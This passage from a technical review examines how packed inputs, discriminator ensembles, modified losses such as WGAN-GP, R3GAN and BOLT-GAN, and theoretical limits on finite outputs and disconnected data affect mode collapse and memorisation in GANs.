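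*PacGAN* explains the benefit with a one-dimensional example. The data are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One generator omits everything below 0.2 and spreads its samples evenly over the rest. Another covers the whole range but puts 30% of its samples in the lower half and 70% in the upper half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data, so by this measure a discriminator of single samples finds them equally bad. Packing separates them:

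| Samples per group | Generator with a gap | Lopsided generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

A group of m real samples includes at least one from the missing fifth with probability 1 − 0.8^m, and a group from the first generator never does. The distance between the groups therefore grows as fast as possible with m, because for any two distributions at distance τ, the distance between groups of m is at most 1 − (1 − τ)^m.

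Packing does not favour coverage over quality, however. The toy models M, which misses half the data, and J, whose output is half junk, both have a packed distance of 1 − ½^m. *PacGAN* acknowledges this symmetry. Packing penalises an error more heavily when it is concentrated, either in a region the generator never reaches or in one that contains only generated samples. The analysis also assumes an optimal discriminator and uses total variation, which the usual GAN losses do not measure.

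The single-point argument also does not apply to packing. Suppose a fixed discriminator of pairs scores two samples from the same mode 0.2 and two samples from different modes 0.8. Under the minimax loss, a generator that produces only one mode has a loss of −0.223, an even mixture of two modes has −0.916, and an even mixture of ten has −1.47. The loss keeps falling as the number of modes rises. One fixed discriminator of pairs can therefore reward any number of distinct outputs, while N fixed discriminators that score single samples can never require more than N.

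The experiments support the argument. The table gives the average number of Stacked MNIST modes that the generator covered, out of 1,000:

| Set-up | One sample | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 79 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Small networks, discriminator half the generator's size | 488 | 841 | 867 | 820 |
| Small networks, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 79 | 485 | 601 | 667 |
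| Small networks, WGAN-GP loss | 314 | 928 | 949 | 966 |

Each figure is an average of at least ten runs, and every DCGAN run with packing covered all 1,000 modes. By comparison, the hypervolume method of Albuquerque and colleagues covered 777 modes with eight discriminators and needed 16 to cover all 1,000.

*PacGAN* also tests whether the larger input layer explains the gain. On a grid of 25 Gaussian clusters, the width of the discriminator's hidden layers made little difference, but packing had a clear effect. With four samples per group, the number of modes covered rose from 17.3 to 24.8, while the share of high-quality samples fell from 94.8% to 93.6%.

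On CelebA faces, reviewers looked for near-duplicates in batches of 1,024 generated images. Depending on the size of the discriminator, they found some in 42% to 100% of the batches from DCGAN and in 0% to 33% of those from a version whose discriminator judged two packed samples together.

This comparison is close to the fair test described above. It has repeated runs, a check on parameters, and separate measures of coverage and quality, although the baseline's settings were not tuned for each test. The exact scores are less certain, because *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) lists PacGAN at 992 modes with a KL divergence of 0.28, while the original PacGAN paper reports 1,000 modes and 0.06.

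### Minibatch discrimination

An older method, minibatch discrimination, uses an extra layer to compute the minibatch features described earlier. In principle it reveals repetition as packing does, but it was much less reliable in *PacGAN*'s tests. On the grid of 25 clusters it found 23.8 modes. On the ring of eight it found only 4.3, and just 37% of its samples were high quality. On Stacked MNIST with the DCGAN networks it covered 24.5 modes, fewer than the plain GAN. With small networks, it covered 837 modes when the discriminator was half the generator's size, about as well as packing did. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, it covered only 264, clearly worse than packing.

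Its extra layer increased the discriminator's parameters from 4.3 million to 48 million, which may have contributed to the instability. These are a competitor's results with a standard implementation, and more tuning might have improved them. Durugkar and colleagues raise a different objection, that the computation needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the batch size, while GMAN's grows only linearly.

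StyleGAN gives its discriminator the standard deviation of features across the batch. Huang and colleagues report that adding this to an earlier GAN raised its coverage of Stacked MNIST only from 857 modes to 881.

### Gradient penalties and WGAN-GP

A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, whose output can be any number. The critic tries to make its average score as much higher on real data than on generated samples as it can, but its slope may not exceed 1 anywhere. WGAN-GP enforces this approximately, by adding a penalty to the critic's loss:

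λ · E[ (‖∇D(x̃)‖ − 1)² ]

Here x̃ is a random point on the line between a real sample and a generated one, ∇D is the gradient of the critic's output with respect to the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A Wasserstein critic helps when a missing mode is far away. If M produces only A, an ordinary discriminator can be flat around A, so its gradient need not point towards B. The ideal Wasserstein critic rises steadily along the line from A to B, however far apart they are. But every sample at A gets the same gradient, and the single-point argument still applies to a fixed critic.

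Lucic and colleagues obtained these average FIDs after tuning each loss separately:

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

WGAN-GP's FID was nearly half that of the non-saturating loss on CelebA but three times as high on MNIST. Changing the loss can matter as much as adding discriminators, but its effect is hard to predict. WGAN-GP also adds a setting to tune, the strength of its gradient penalty. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) describes this as a drawback, because a fixed training budget then covers fewer of the possible combinations of settings.

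### R3GAN

R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues introduced, is the strongest recent case for a single discriminator. Its loss is relativistic, meaning that the discriminator compares each generated sample with a real one. With σ for the sigmoid function, the discriminator raises and the generator lowers

E[ log σ( D(x) − D(G(z)) ) ]

An ordinary discriminator can often separate all the real data from all the generated samples with one boundary. The generator can then lower its loss by moving every sample just across that boundary, wherever it lies. Huang and colleagues argue that pairing each real sample with a generated one keeps a boundary near each real image, which prevents this collapse. They rely on an earlier proof that the relativistic loss has no local minima where modes are missing.

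This describes the loss when the discriminator can respond. The single-point argument still applies to a fixed discriminator, because the relativistic loss is also an average over the generator's samples. The earlier proof also does not ensure that gradient descent finds the right solution, and Huang and colleagues prove that the unpenalised loss does not always converge.

They therefore add two gradient penalties, R1 and R2. R1 is proportional to the average squared slope of D at real images, and R2 to the same average at generated images. Both push the slope towards 0, whereas WGAN-GP pushes it towards 1. The slope should be 0 once the generator matches the data, because any other slope would push the generator away again. With either penalty, training provably converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

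In a test on Stacked MNIST with small networks, training diverged with R1 alone. With both penalties, the ordinary GAN loss covered 693 modes with a KL divergence of 0.93, and the relativistic loss covered all 1,000 with a divergence of 0.08. Only the loss differed between these two runs, which is good evidence that changing the loss can fix coverage without extra discriminators, though Huang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. The full R3GAN reached a divergence of 0.029, close to what a perfect generator would score from sampling noise alone.

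On photographs, most of the improvement came from modernising the networks. In a StyleGAN2 stripped of its special features, the new loss lowered FID on FFHQ faces from 12.46 to 11.65. Modernising both networks then lowered it to 7.05, so the loss accounts for about 15% of the total fall. Huang and colleagues could plausibly argue that the stable loss made the new networks possible, but they did not test this by training those networks with the old loss.

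The next table gives FID and nearest-neighbour recall after full training:

| Dataset | R3GAN | Other GAN |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 256 × 256 | 2.75 / 0.49 | StyleGAN2: 3.78 / 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 / 0.57 | StyleGAN-XL: 1.85 / 0.47 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 / 0.59 | BigGAN-deep: 4.06 / 0.48 |

The CIFAR-10 row is especially relevant to ensembles. StyleGAN-XL is derived from Projected GAN and uses a pretrained ImageNet classifier in its discriminator, which has 125 million parameters. R3GAN's generator and discriminator together have about 40 million parameters and use no pretraining. StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID, though its ImageNet features may make that score misleadingly good, and R3GAN has clearly higher recall. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the discriminator's effect, and Huang and colleagues do not report precision.

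### BOLT-GAN

Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, start from the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve in telling real samples from generated ones. Their critic gives each sample a score h between 0 and 1. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the following is an upper limit on that error rate:

½ − ½ ( E_data[h] − E_gen[h] )

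The critic is trained to lower this limit and the generator to raise it. The difference in brackets is the Wasserstein objective with a bounded score. BOLT-GAN also uses WGAN-GP's gradient penalty, without which FID stayed above 300 on CIFAR-10.

The main comparison gives both methods the same networks, optimiser, penalty strength and 20 epochs of training. Each cell gives FID, precision and recall:

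| Dataset | WGAN-GP | BOLT-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.0 / 0.714 / 0.183 | 44.2 / 0.763 / 0.352 |
| Churches | 43.5 / 0.681 / 0.176 | 14.8 / 0.750 / 0.411 |
| Bedrooms | 102.5 / 0.388 / 0.098 | 28.4 / 0.598 / 0.450 |
| CelebA | 10.3 / 0.672 / 0.104 | 9.2 / 0.840 / 0.548 |

BOLT-GAN improved both precision and recall on every dataset, with one critic and the same amount of training. This comparison meets more of the conditions for a fair test than those in most ensemble papers, although the table reports single runs. The WGAN-GP baseline may also be weak. Mangalam and Garg report reaching an FID of 19.2 with WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10. BOLT-GAN had only a small lead over a single discriminator with a hinge loss and normalised weights, scoring 34.9 against 35.8 on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs.

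Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues also counted modes on a grid of 25 Gaussian clusters. BOLT-GAN and WGAN-GP, with one critic each, covered all 25 with each of three random seeds. The non-saturating GAN covered eight, five and five modes, an average of 6.0.

This is weaker evidence for a single critic than it looks, because a mode counted as covered if one sample fell within 0.15 of its centre, and the samples were widely scattered. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues also divided the square into small cells and compared the share of real and generated samples in each, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. BOLT-GAN and WGAN-GP scored 0.96, worse than the non-saturating GAN's 0.91. Comparing two sets of 5,000 real samples would give a score of about 0.14.

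If samples were scattered uniformly over the whole square, about ten of every 5,000 would land near each centre. They would almost always cover all 25 modes, with a mismatch of about 0.95. The mode count therefore cannot distinguish these two critics' generators from random noise. BOLT-GAN's recall on photographs is better evidence of coverage.

### Adding an ensemble to a better loss

Supporters of ensembles can reply that multiple discriminators and modified losses can be used together. Neyshabur and colleagues describe modified losses as complementary to their random projections and expect the combination to help. They also suggest limiting the computation by keeping a large set of discriminators and using only a few at each step.

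Choi and Han provide some evidence for this view. Ten MCL-GAN discriminators improved the CIFAR-10 FID of StyleGAN2, a much stronger baseline than DCGAN, by about a fifth. Each training step took 1.9% longer, and memory use did not change. So little extra computation cannot plausibly explain the gain, although luck or the choice of settings could explain some of it.

Their CelebA results with DCGAN show how an ensemble and a better loss overlap:

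| Loss | Discriminators | FID | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN loss | 1 | 30.93 | 0.834 | 0.839 |
| Original GAN loss | 5 | 16.88 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Squared-error loss | 1 | 19.87 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Squared-error loss | 10 | 17.81 | 0.950 | 0.952 |

Changing the loss while keeping one discriminator achieved 79% of the fall in FID that five discriminators achieved with the original loss, about three quarters of the gain in recall, and nearly 90% of the gain in precision. Adding discriminators to the squared-error loss still improved all three scores, but by much less. Huang and colleagues did not try several discriminators with the R3GAN loss, which would be a harder test of whether an ensemble still helps.

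## Limits that ensembles share with single discriminators

An ensemble can do better than a single discriminator and still share some of its limits. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, the paper that introduced MIX+GAN, describes the best-known limit, which concerns generators that can produce only a finite list of images.

### A finite list can fool every discriminator

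Suppose that every discriminator has p parameters. Arora, Ge and colleagues proved that a generator with only about

p log p / ε²

distinct outputs can come within ε of fooling all of them. Fooling a discriminator completely means that it does no better than guessing. The list can be a random draw from the data. If the data have far more modes than the list has images, the generator misses most of them.

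An earlier section showed that N fixed discriminators can require at most N distinct outputs, a limit that disappears once they learn. The new limit remains, because one list fools every possible setting of the discriminator's weights, including the best response to that list. The proof has four steps:

1. Fix the weights of one discriminator and draw m images from the data. Its average score on these images is probably close to its average over the whole distribution. The chance of a large gap shrinks exponentially in m·ε².
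2. Nearly equal weights give nearly equal scores, so a finite grid of weight settings can represent all of them. With p weights, the grid needs about e^(p log(p/ε)) points.
3. The chance of a large gap anywhere on the grid is at most the number of grid points times the chance for one. This is tiny once m exceeds a constant times p log(p/ε)/ε².
4. Every other discriminator is close to some grid point, so its gap is small too.

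The proof requires bounded scores, so it applies to the original GAN loss only if the logarithm is modified slightly to keep it finite. More training data does not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

For real networks, this limit is high. PacGAN's discriminator for Stacked MNIST has 4.32 million parameters, so with ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 432 million before including the logarithm and the constant. By contrast, the birthday-paradox test suggested that a DCGAN could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces. The theorem therefore limits how much variety discriminators can enforce, but it does not explain why real GANs produce so much less.

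### What adding discriminators changes

If N discriminators have the same architecture and each computes its own loss, the same list brings all N losses within ε of the guessing level. The mean, softmax and maximum of these losses are then also within ε of that level, so adding discriminators does not require a longer list from the generator.

Using different architectures barely changes this. With N architectures of at most p parameters each, the grid in step 2 has at most N times as many points, which adds only log N to p log p. The same holds for discriminators with different fixed random projections.

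When an ensemble consists of heads on frozen pretrained networks, p counts only the trained weights, which makes the bound lower than for an ordinary discriminator of the same total size. Yet these ensembles produced some of the larger gains in recall reported in earlier sections, so the bound is evidently a poor guide to which discriminators work best.

Combining the outputs of the N members through further trained layers before computing the loss can raise the limit. This creates one discriminator with at least Np parameters, and the limit grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count. MCL-GAN does something similar by taking the highest score for each sample, although its members share most of their parameters.

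The larger network also needs more data. By the same argument, about p log p/ε² training images are enough to keep the training loss within ε of its value on the full distribution. A joint network N times as large needs about N times as many images for the same guarantee, while an ensemble whose members are scored separately needs barely more than a single member does.

A discriminator of unlimited power would detect any generator that samples from a finite list, but it would also reject a perfect generator. In an example from Arora, Ge and colleagues, the Wasserstein distance between two separate samples from the same high-dimensional Gaussian is almost certainly at least 1.1 unless the samples are exponentially large, although the distance between the underlying distributions is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still describes this dilemma, in which weak discriminators can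 miss mode collapse, but stronger ones are harder to train and need more data.

### Equilibria of finite mixtures

A GAN may have no equilibrium, that is, no pair of networks in which neither can gain by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in fixed moves either, but it has one if the players choose at random. A GAN with an infinite mixture of generators also has an equilibrium, since the mixture could assign a generator to every point in the data.

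Arora, Ge and colleagues proved that a finite mixture of generators can reach an approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that always outputs ½. If a generator can concentrate on any single point, about p log p/ε² generators, chosen with equal probability, are enough to ensure that neither side can gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

The mixture of generators can also be folded into one network with an extra layer and about p² log p/ε² parameters. An additional random input switches one generator on and the others off.

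This result motivated MIX+GAN, but it gives little assurance about coverage. Each generator in the mixture could produce a single image, which would make the mixture another finite list. MIX+GAN also uses about five generators, not millions, and training may not find an equilibrium even if one exists. The theory gives no reason to mix discriminators either, since a single one that always outputs ½ is enough.

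### Discriminators matched to the generator

The finite-list theorem allows the generator to produce any distribution. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, showed that discriminators of moderate size can guarantee diversity if the generator is more restricted. Their guarantee has four conditions:

- The data distribution belongs to the family of distributions that the generator can produce.
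- That family is well behaved. They covered Gaussians, mixtures of Gaussians, exponential families, and certain neural networks that never map two noise vectors to the same output.
- The discriminators can distinguish members of the family about as well as any function of limited slope could, and are small enough to generalise from the training data.
- Training succeeds, so that even the best of these discriminators finds little difference between real and generated samples.

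For Gaussians, discriminators with a single ReLU unit are enough. For invertible networks, the argument uses the log density ratio. An invertible generator with ℓ layers has a log density that a network with at most ℓ + 1 layers can compute. A discriminator with one more layer can therefore compute f(x) = log p(x) − log q(x), where p is the data density and q the generator's. The difference between its average scores on real and generated samples is

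E_data[f] − E_gen[f] = KL(p || q) + KL(q || p)

If no discriminator in the class detects a large difference, both KL divergences must be small, which rules out both missing data and bad samples. D2GAN with equal weights minimises the sum of these two divergences.

Images probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and the KL divergence between two distributions on such surfaces is usually infinite. For generators whose outputs lie on such surfaces, Bai and colleagues added a little noise to both distributions and proved a weaker guarantee in Wasserstein distance.

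They also trained small Wasserstein GANs on a circle and a spiral in two dimensions. The discriminator's estimate of the Wasserstein distance closely followed the true value, so they suspect that poor diversity in practice comes from optimisation. Results on such simple data give limited support for a claim about photographs.

Some restriction on the generator is necessary even with very large discriminators. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses pseudorandom generators from cryptography. These stretch m random bits into a longer string of d bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random, although at most 2^m of the 2^d possible strings can occur.

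"Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs" shows that, if a simple type of pseudorandom generator exists, there are shallow GAN generators whose output is far from the data in Wasserstein distance, yet no discriminator whose size, depth and slope grow only polynomially can detect the difference. Making a joint discriminator larger therefore cannot guarantee coverage in general at any practical size. But the generators in the proof are deliberate constructions, and ordinary training may never produce one.

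### Data in separate pieces

The generator may also be unable to match the data. Pictures of birds and pictures of cats may form separate sets, with no path between them that passes only through realistic images. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) gives a one-dimensional example in which half the data are at −2 and half at 2, and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. A continuous generator that reaches both points must also produce every value between them.

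*Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) proves that when data lies in separate closed pieces, current one-step generators must place some samples outside the data or drop a piece. Suppose a continuous generator matched data in two such pieces, A and B. The noise vectors that map to A would form a closed set, as would those that map to B, and the two sets would not overlap. Together they would have probability 1, and because Gaussian noise can occur anywhere, they would have to fill the whole noise space. This is impossible because a connected space cannot be divided into two nonempty closed sets that do not overlap.

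The share of samples that a generator must place outside the data depends on how sharply its output can change as the noise changes. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) assumes Gaussian noise and a generator with Lipschitz constant L, so moving the noise by one unit moves the output by at most L. It also assumes that the data lie in two equally common pieces at distance D and that the generator produces both equally often.

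With precision α, each piece takes up a region of noise with probability α/2. The two regions must be at least D/L apart. Widening each by D/(2L) therefore creates no overlap, so the total probability of the widened regions is at most 1. Among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least when widened. This gives

α ≤ 2Φ( −D/(2L) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Tanielian and colleagues state a looser version of the bound, which gives 0.55 at D = 2L instead of 0.32.

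| D/L | Highest precision with equal coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.05 |

The bound also implies that once D is more than about 1.35L, dropping a mode gives a lower total variation distance from the data than covering both equally. A generator that covers only one of the two pieces has a distance of 0.5. One that covers both equally has a distance of at least 1 − α, which exceeds 0.5 beyond that value of D.

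More modes need more boundaries between them. In tests by Tanielian and colleagues, precision levelled off at around 80% with nine Gaussian clusters and came close to zero with 25 clusters placed far enough apart.

Gaussian clusters are not strictly separate, since their tails overlap, but they have a similar effect. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved that matching two equal clusters exactly requires

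L ≥ σ · exp( d²/(8σ²) )

where d is the distance between their centres and σ is their standard deviation. With σ = 1, this gives at least 90 for centres six apart and about 268,000 for centres ten apart. A single cluster needs only L = 1. Many GANs deliberately limit how steep the generator can be in order to stabilise training, which makes separate modes harder to produce.

Extra discriminators cannot remove this limit, because it comes from the generator and its noise, regardless of the loss. They can only change the balance between steeper transitions, more bad samples and missing modes. The trade-off need not be severe. R3GAN's single generator covered all 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST in nearly the right proportions, although that test does not measure how many samples fall between modes.

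Extra generators can remove the limit, because choosing one at random lets the output jump between separate pieces. Khayatkhoei and colleagues trained ten generators on separate line segments and, as in MGAN, rewarded the generators for being identifiable. Equal weights failed because there were more generators than segments. Some generators had to share a segment without overlapping, which left parts of the segments uncovered.

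The weights were then learned by estimating how much of the real data belonged to each generator. The surplus generators' weights fell to almost nothing, and the remaining generators covered the segments correctly in all five runs.

Multi-step diffusion models seem to avoid the problem in another way. Salmona and colleagues found that these models could produce separate modes while the Lipschitz constant of the underlying network stayed fairly small, because repeated applications of the network build up the steep transition. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) warns that restricting the network too much would still cause mode collapse. Distilling such a model into one step brings back the original limit, and *One-Step Generative Flows from Unpaired Data* (2026) proves a related impossibility result for one-step flows.

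### Rejecting samples between modes

Tanielian and colleagues proposed a way to remove samples that fall between modes without retraining the generator. A generator's output changes steeply with the noise where it crosses a gap between modes, so samples from steep regions are likely to be bad. Their method estimates the steepness at each noise vector by adding small random changes and measuring how far the output moves, then rejects the steepest samples. On nine Gaussian clusters, keeping the 70% of samples with the lowest steepness gave almost perfect precision.

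For images, they compared this with the mixture of generators by Khayatkhoei and colleagues. Each cell gives precision and then recall, in percent:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 91.2 / 93.7 | 86.3 / 88.2 |
| WGAN-GP, keeping 90% of samples | 92.5 / 92.9 | 88.6 / 86.6 |
| WGAN-GP, keeping 80% of samples | 93.3 / 91.8 | 89.8 / 84.9 |
| Mixture of generators | 93.4 / 92.3 | 87.4 / 88.1 |

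The table does not fully support Tanielian and colleagues' conclusion that mixtures are unnecessary. On MNIST, the mixture did at least as well as the 80% version on both measures. On Fashion-MNIST, the mixture raised precision by about a point with almost no loss of recall, while rejection raised precision more but clearly reduced recall.

With BigGAN, rejecting steep samples worked better than ordinary truncation on varied ImageNet classes such as bubbles, though ordinary truncation was well suited to simpler classes such as parachutes.

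### Rare modes

A mode can also disappear because it is rare. If one in 1,000 training images belongs to it, a batch of 64 has no example of it 94% of the time. If eight discriminators split the batch, each receives no example of it in more than 99% of updates.

Even a perfect discriminator barely penalises a generator for missing a very small mode. If scores lie between 0 and 1, leaving out 0.1% of the data changes the gap between the average real and generated scores by at most 0.001. Averaging more discriminators or taking the highest loss cannot raise this limit. MCL-GAN's specialised discriminators are unlikely to help either, because its balance loss favours giving each one an equal share of the data, so a tiny mode would probably not get its own discriminator.

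*Inclusive GAN* (2020) adds a reconstruction objective, so that real images from minority groups enter the generator's loss directly.

Other methods change how often rare images appear in training. *Leverage Score Sampling for Complete Mode Coverage in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) draws unusual images more often, which made the generator's output more uniform across modes. However, a generator trained this way may produce rare modes more often than they occur in the real data. *Self-Diagnosing GAN* (2021) also emphasises underrepresented real images.

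Mixtures of generators can still miss modes. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* tested them on artificial data with a small, separate mode. AdaGAN, which gives missed examples more weight, produced almost no samples in that mode, and the average log likelihood of the mode's data was −967.64, compared with −1.28 for a mixture designed to cover every data point. On clothing images mixed with a very small number of MNIST digits, MGAN produced no 1s.

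### Copying the training data

A generator could reproduce only the training images. Arora, Ge and colleagues point out that its distance from the training set would then be almost zero, even if its distance from the true distribution were large. Adding discriminators that train on the same images would not necessarily expose the copying.

The usual scores can even reward a generator for copying its training images. Suppose a generator outputs training images picked at random, and the evaluation uses the training set as the real data. With equal sample sizes and k = 5, its expected coverage is about 0.99, higher than the 0.97 expected of a perfect generator. If the evaluation instead used an equally large set of unseen real images, coverage would fall only to about 0.91, and that drop would come from repeated images.

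Experiments show that standard scores can fail to detect memorisation. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports that FID improved as the share of copied medical scans increased. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) reports that standard metrics missed memorisation in some generators. Its test searches for the noise vector from which the generator best reproduces a given image. If the generator reproduces training images more accurately than unseen ones, it has probably memorised some of the training images.

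*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) describes a more common test, which checks whether generated samples are closer to the training set than real test samples are. The test requires a good measure of distance, because a slightly shifted copy of an image can differ from the original in almost every pixel.

Khayatkhoei and colleagues argue that an ordinary GAN cannot memorise a dataset exactly, because a finite set of images is disconnected. A steep generator could still come close by producing few samples between the copies. In practice, GANs seem to lose variety more often than they copy. *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* (2023) reports no exact copies of the training data among about a million samples from GANs trained on genetic sequences, but its check would not have detected near copies.
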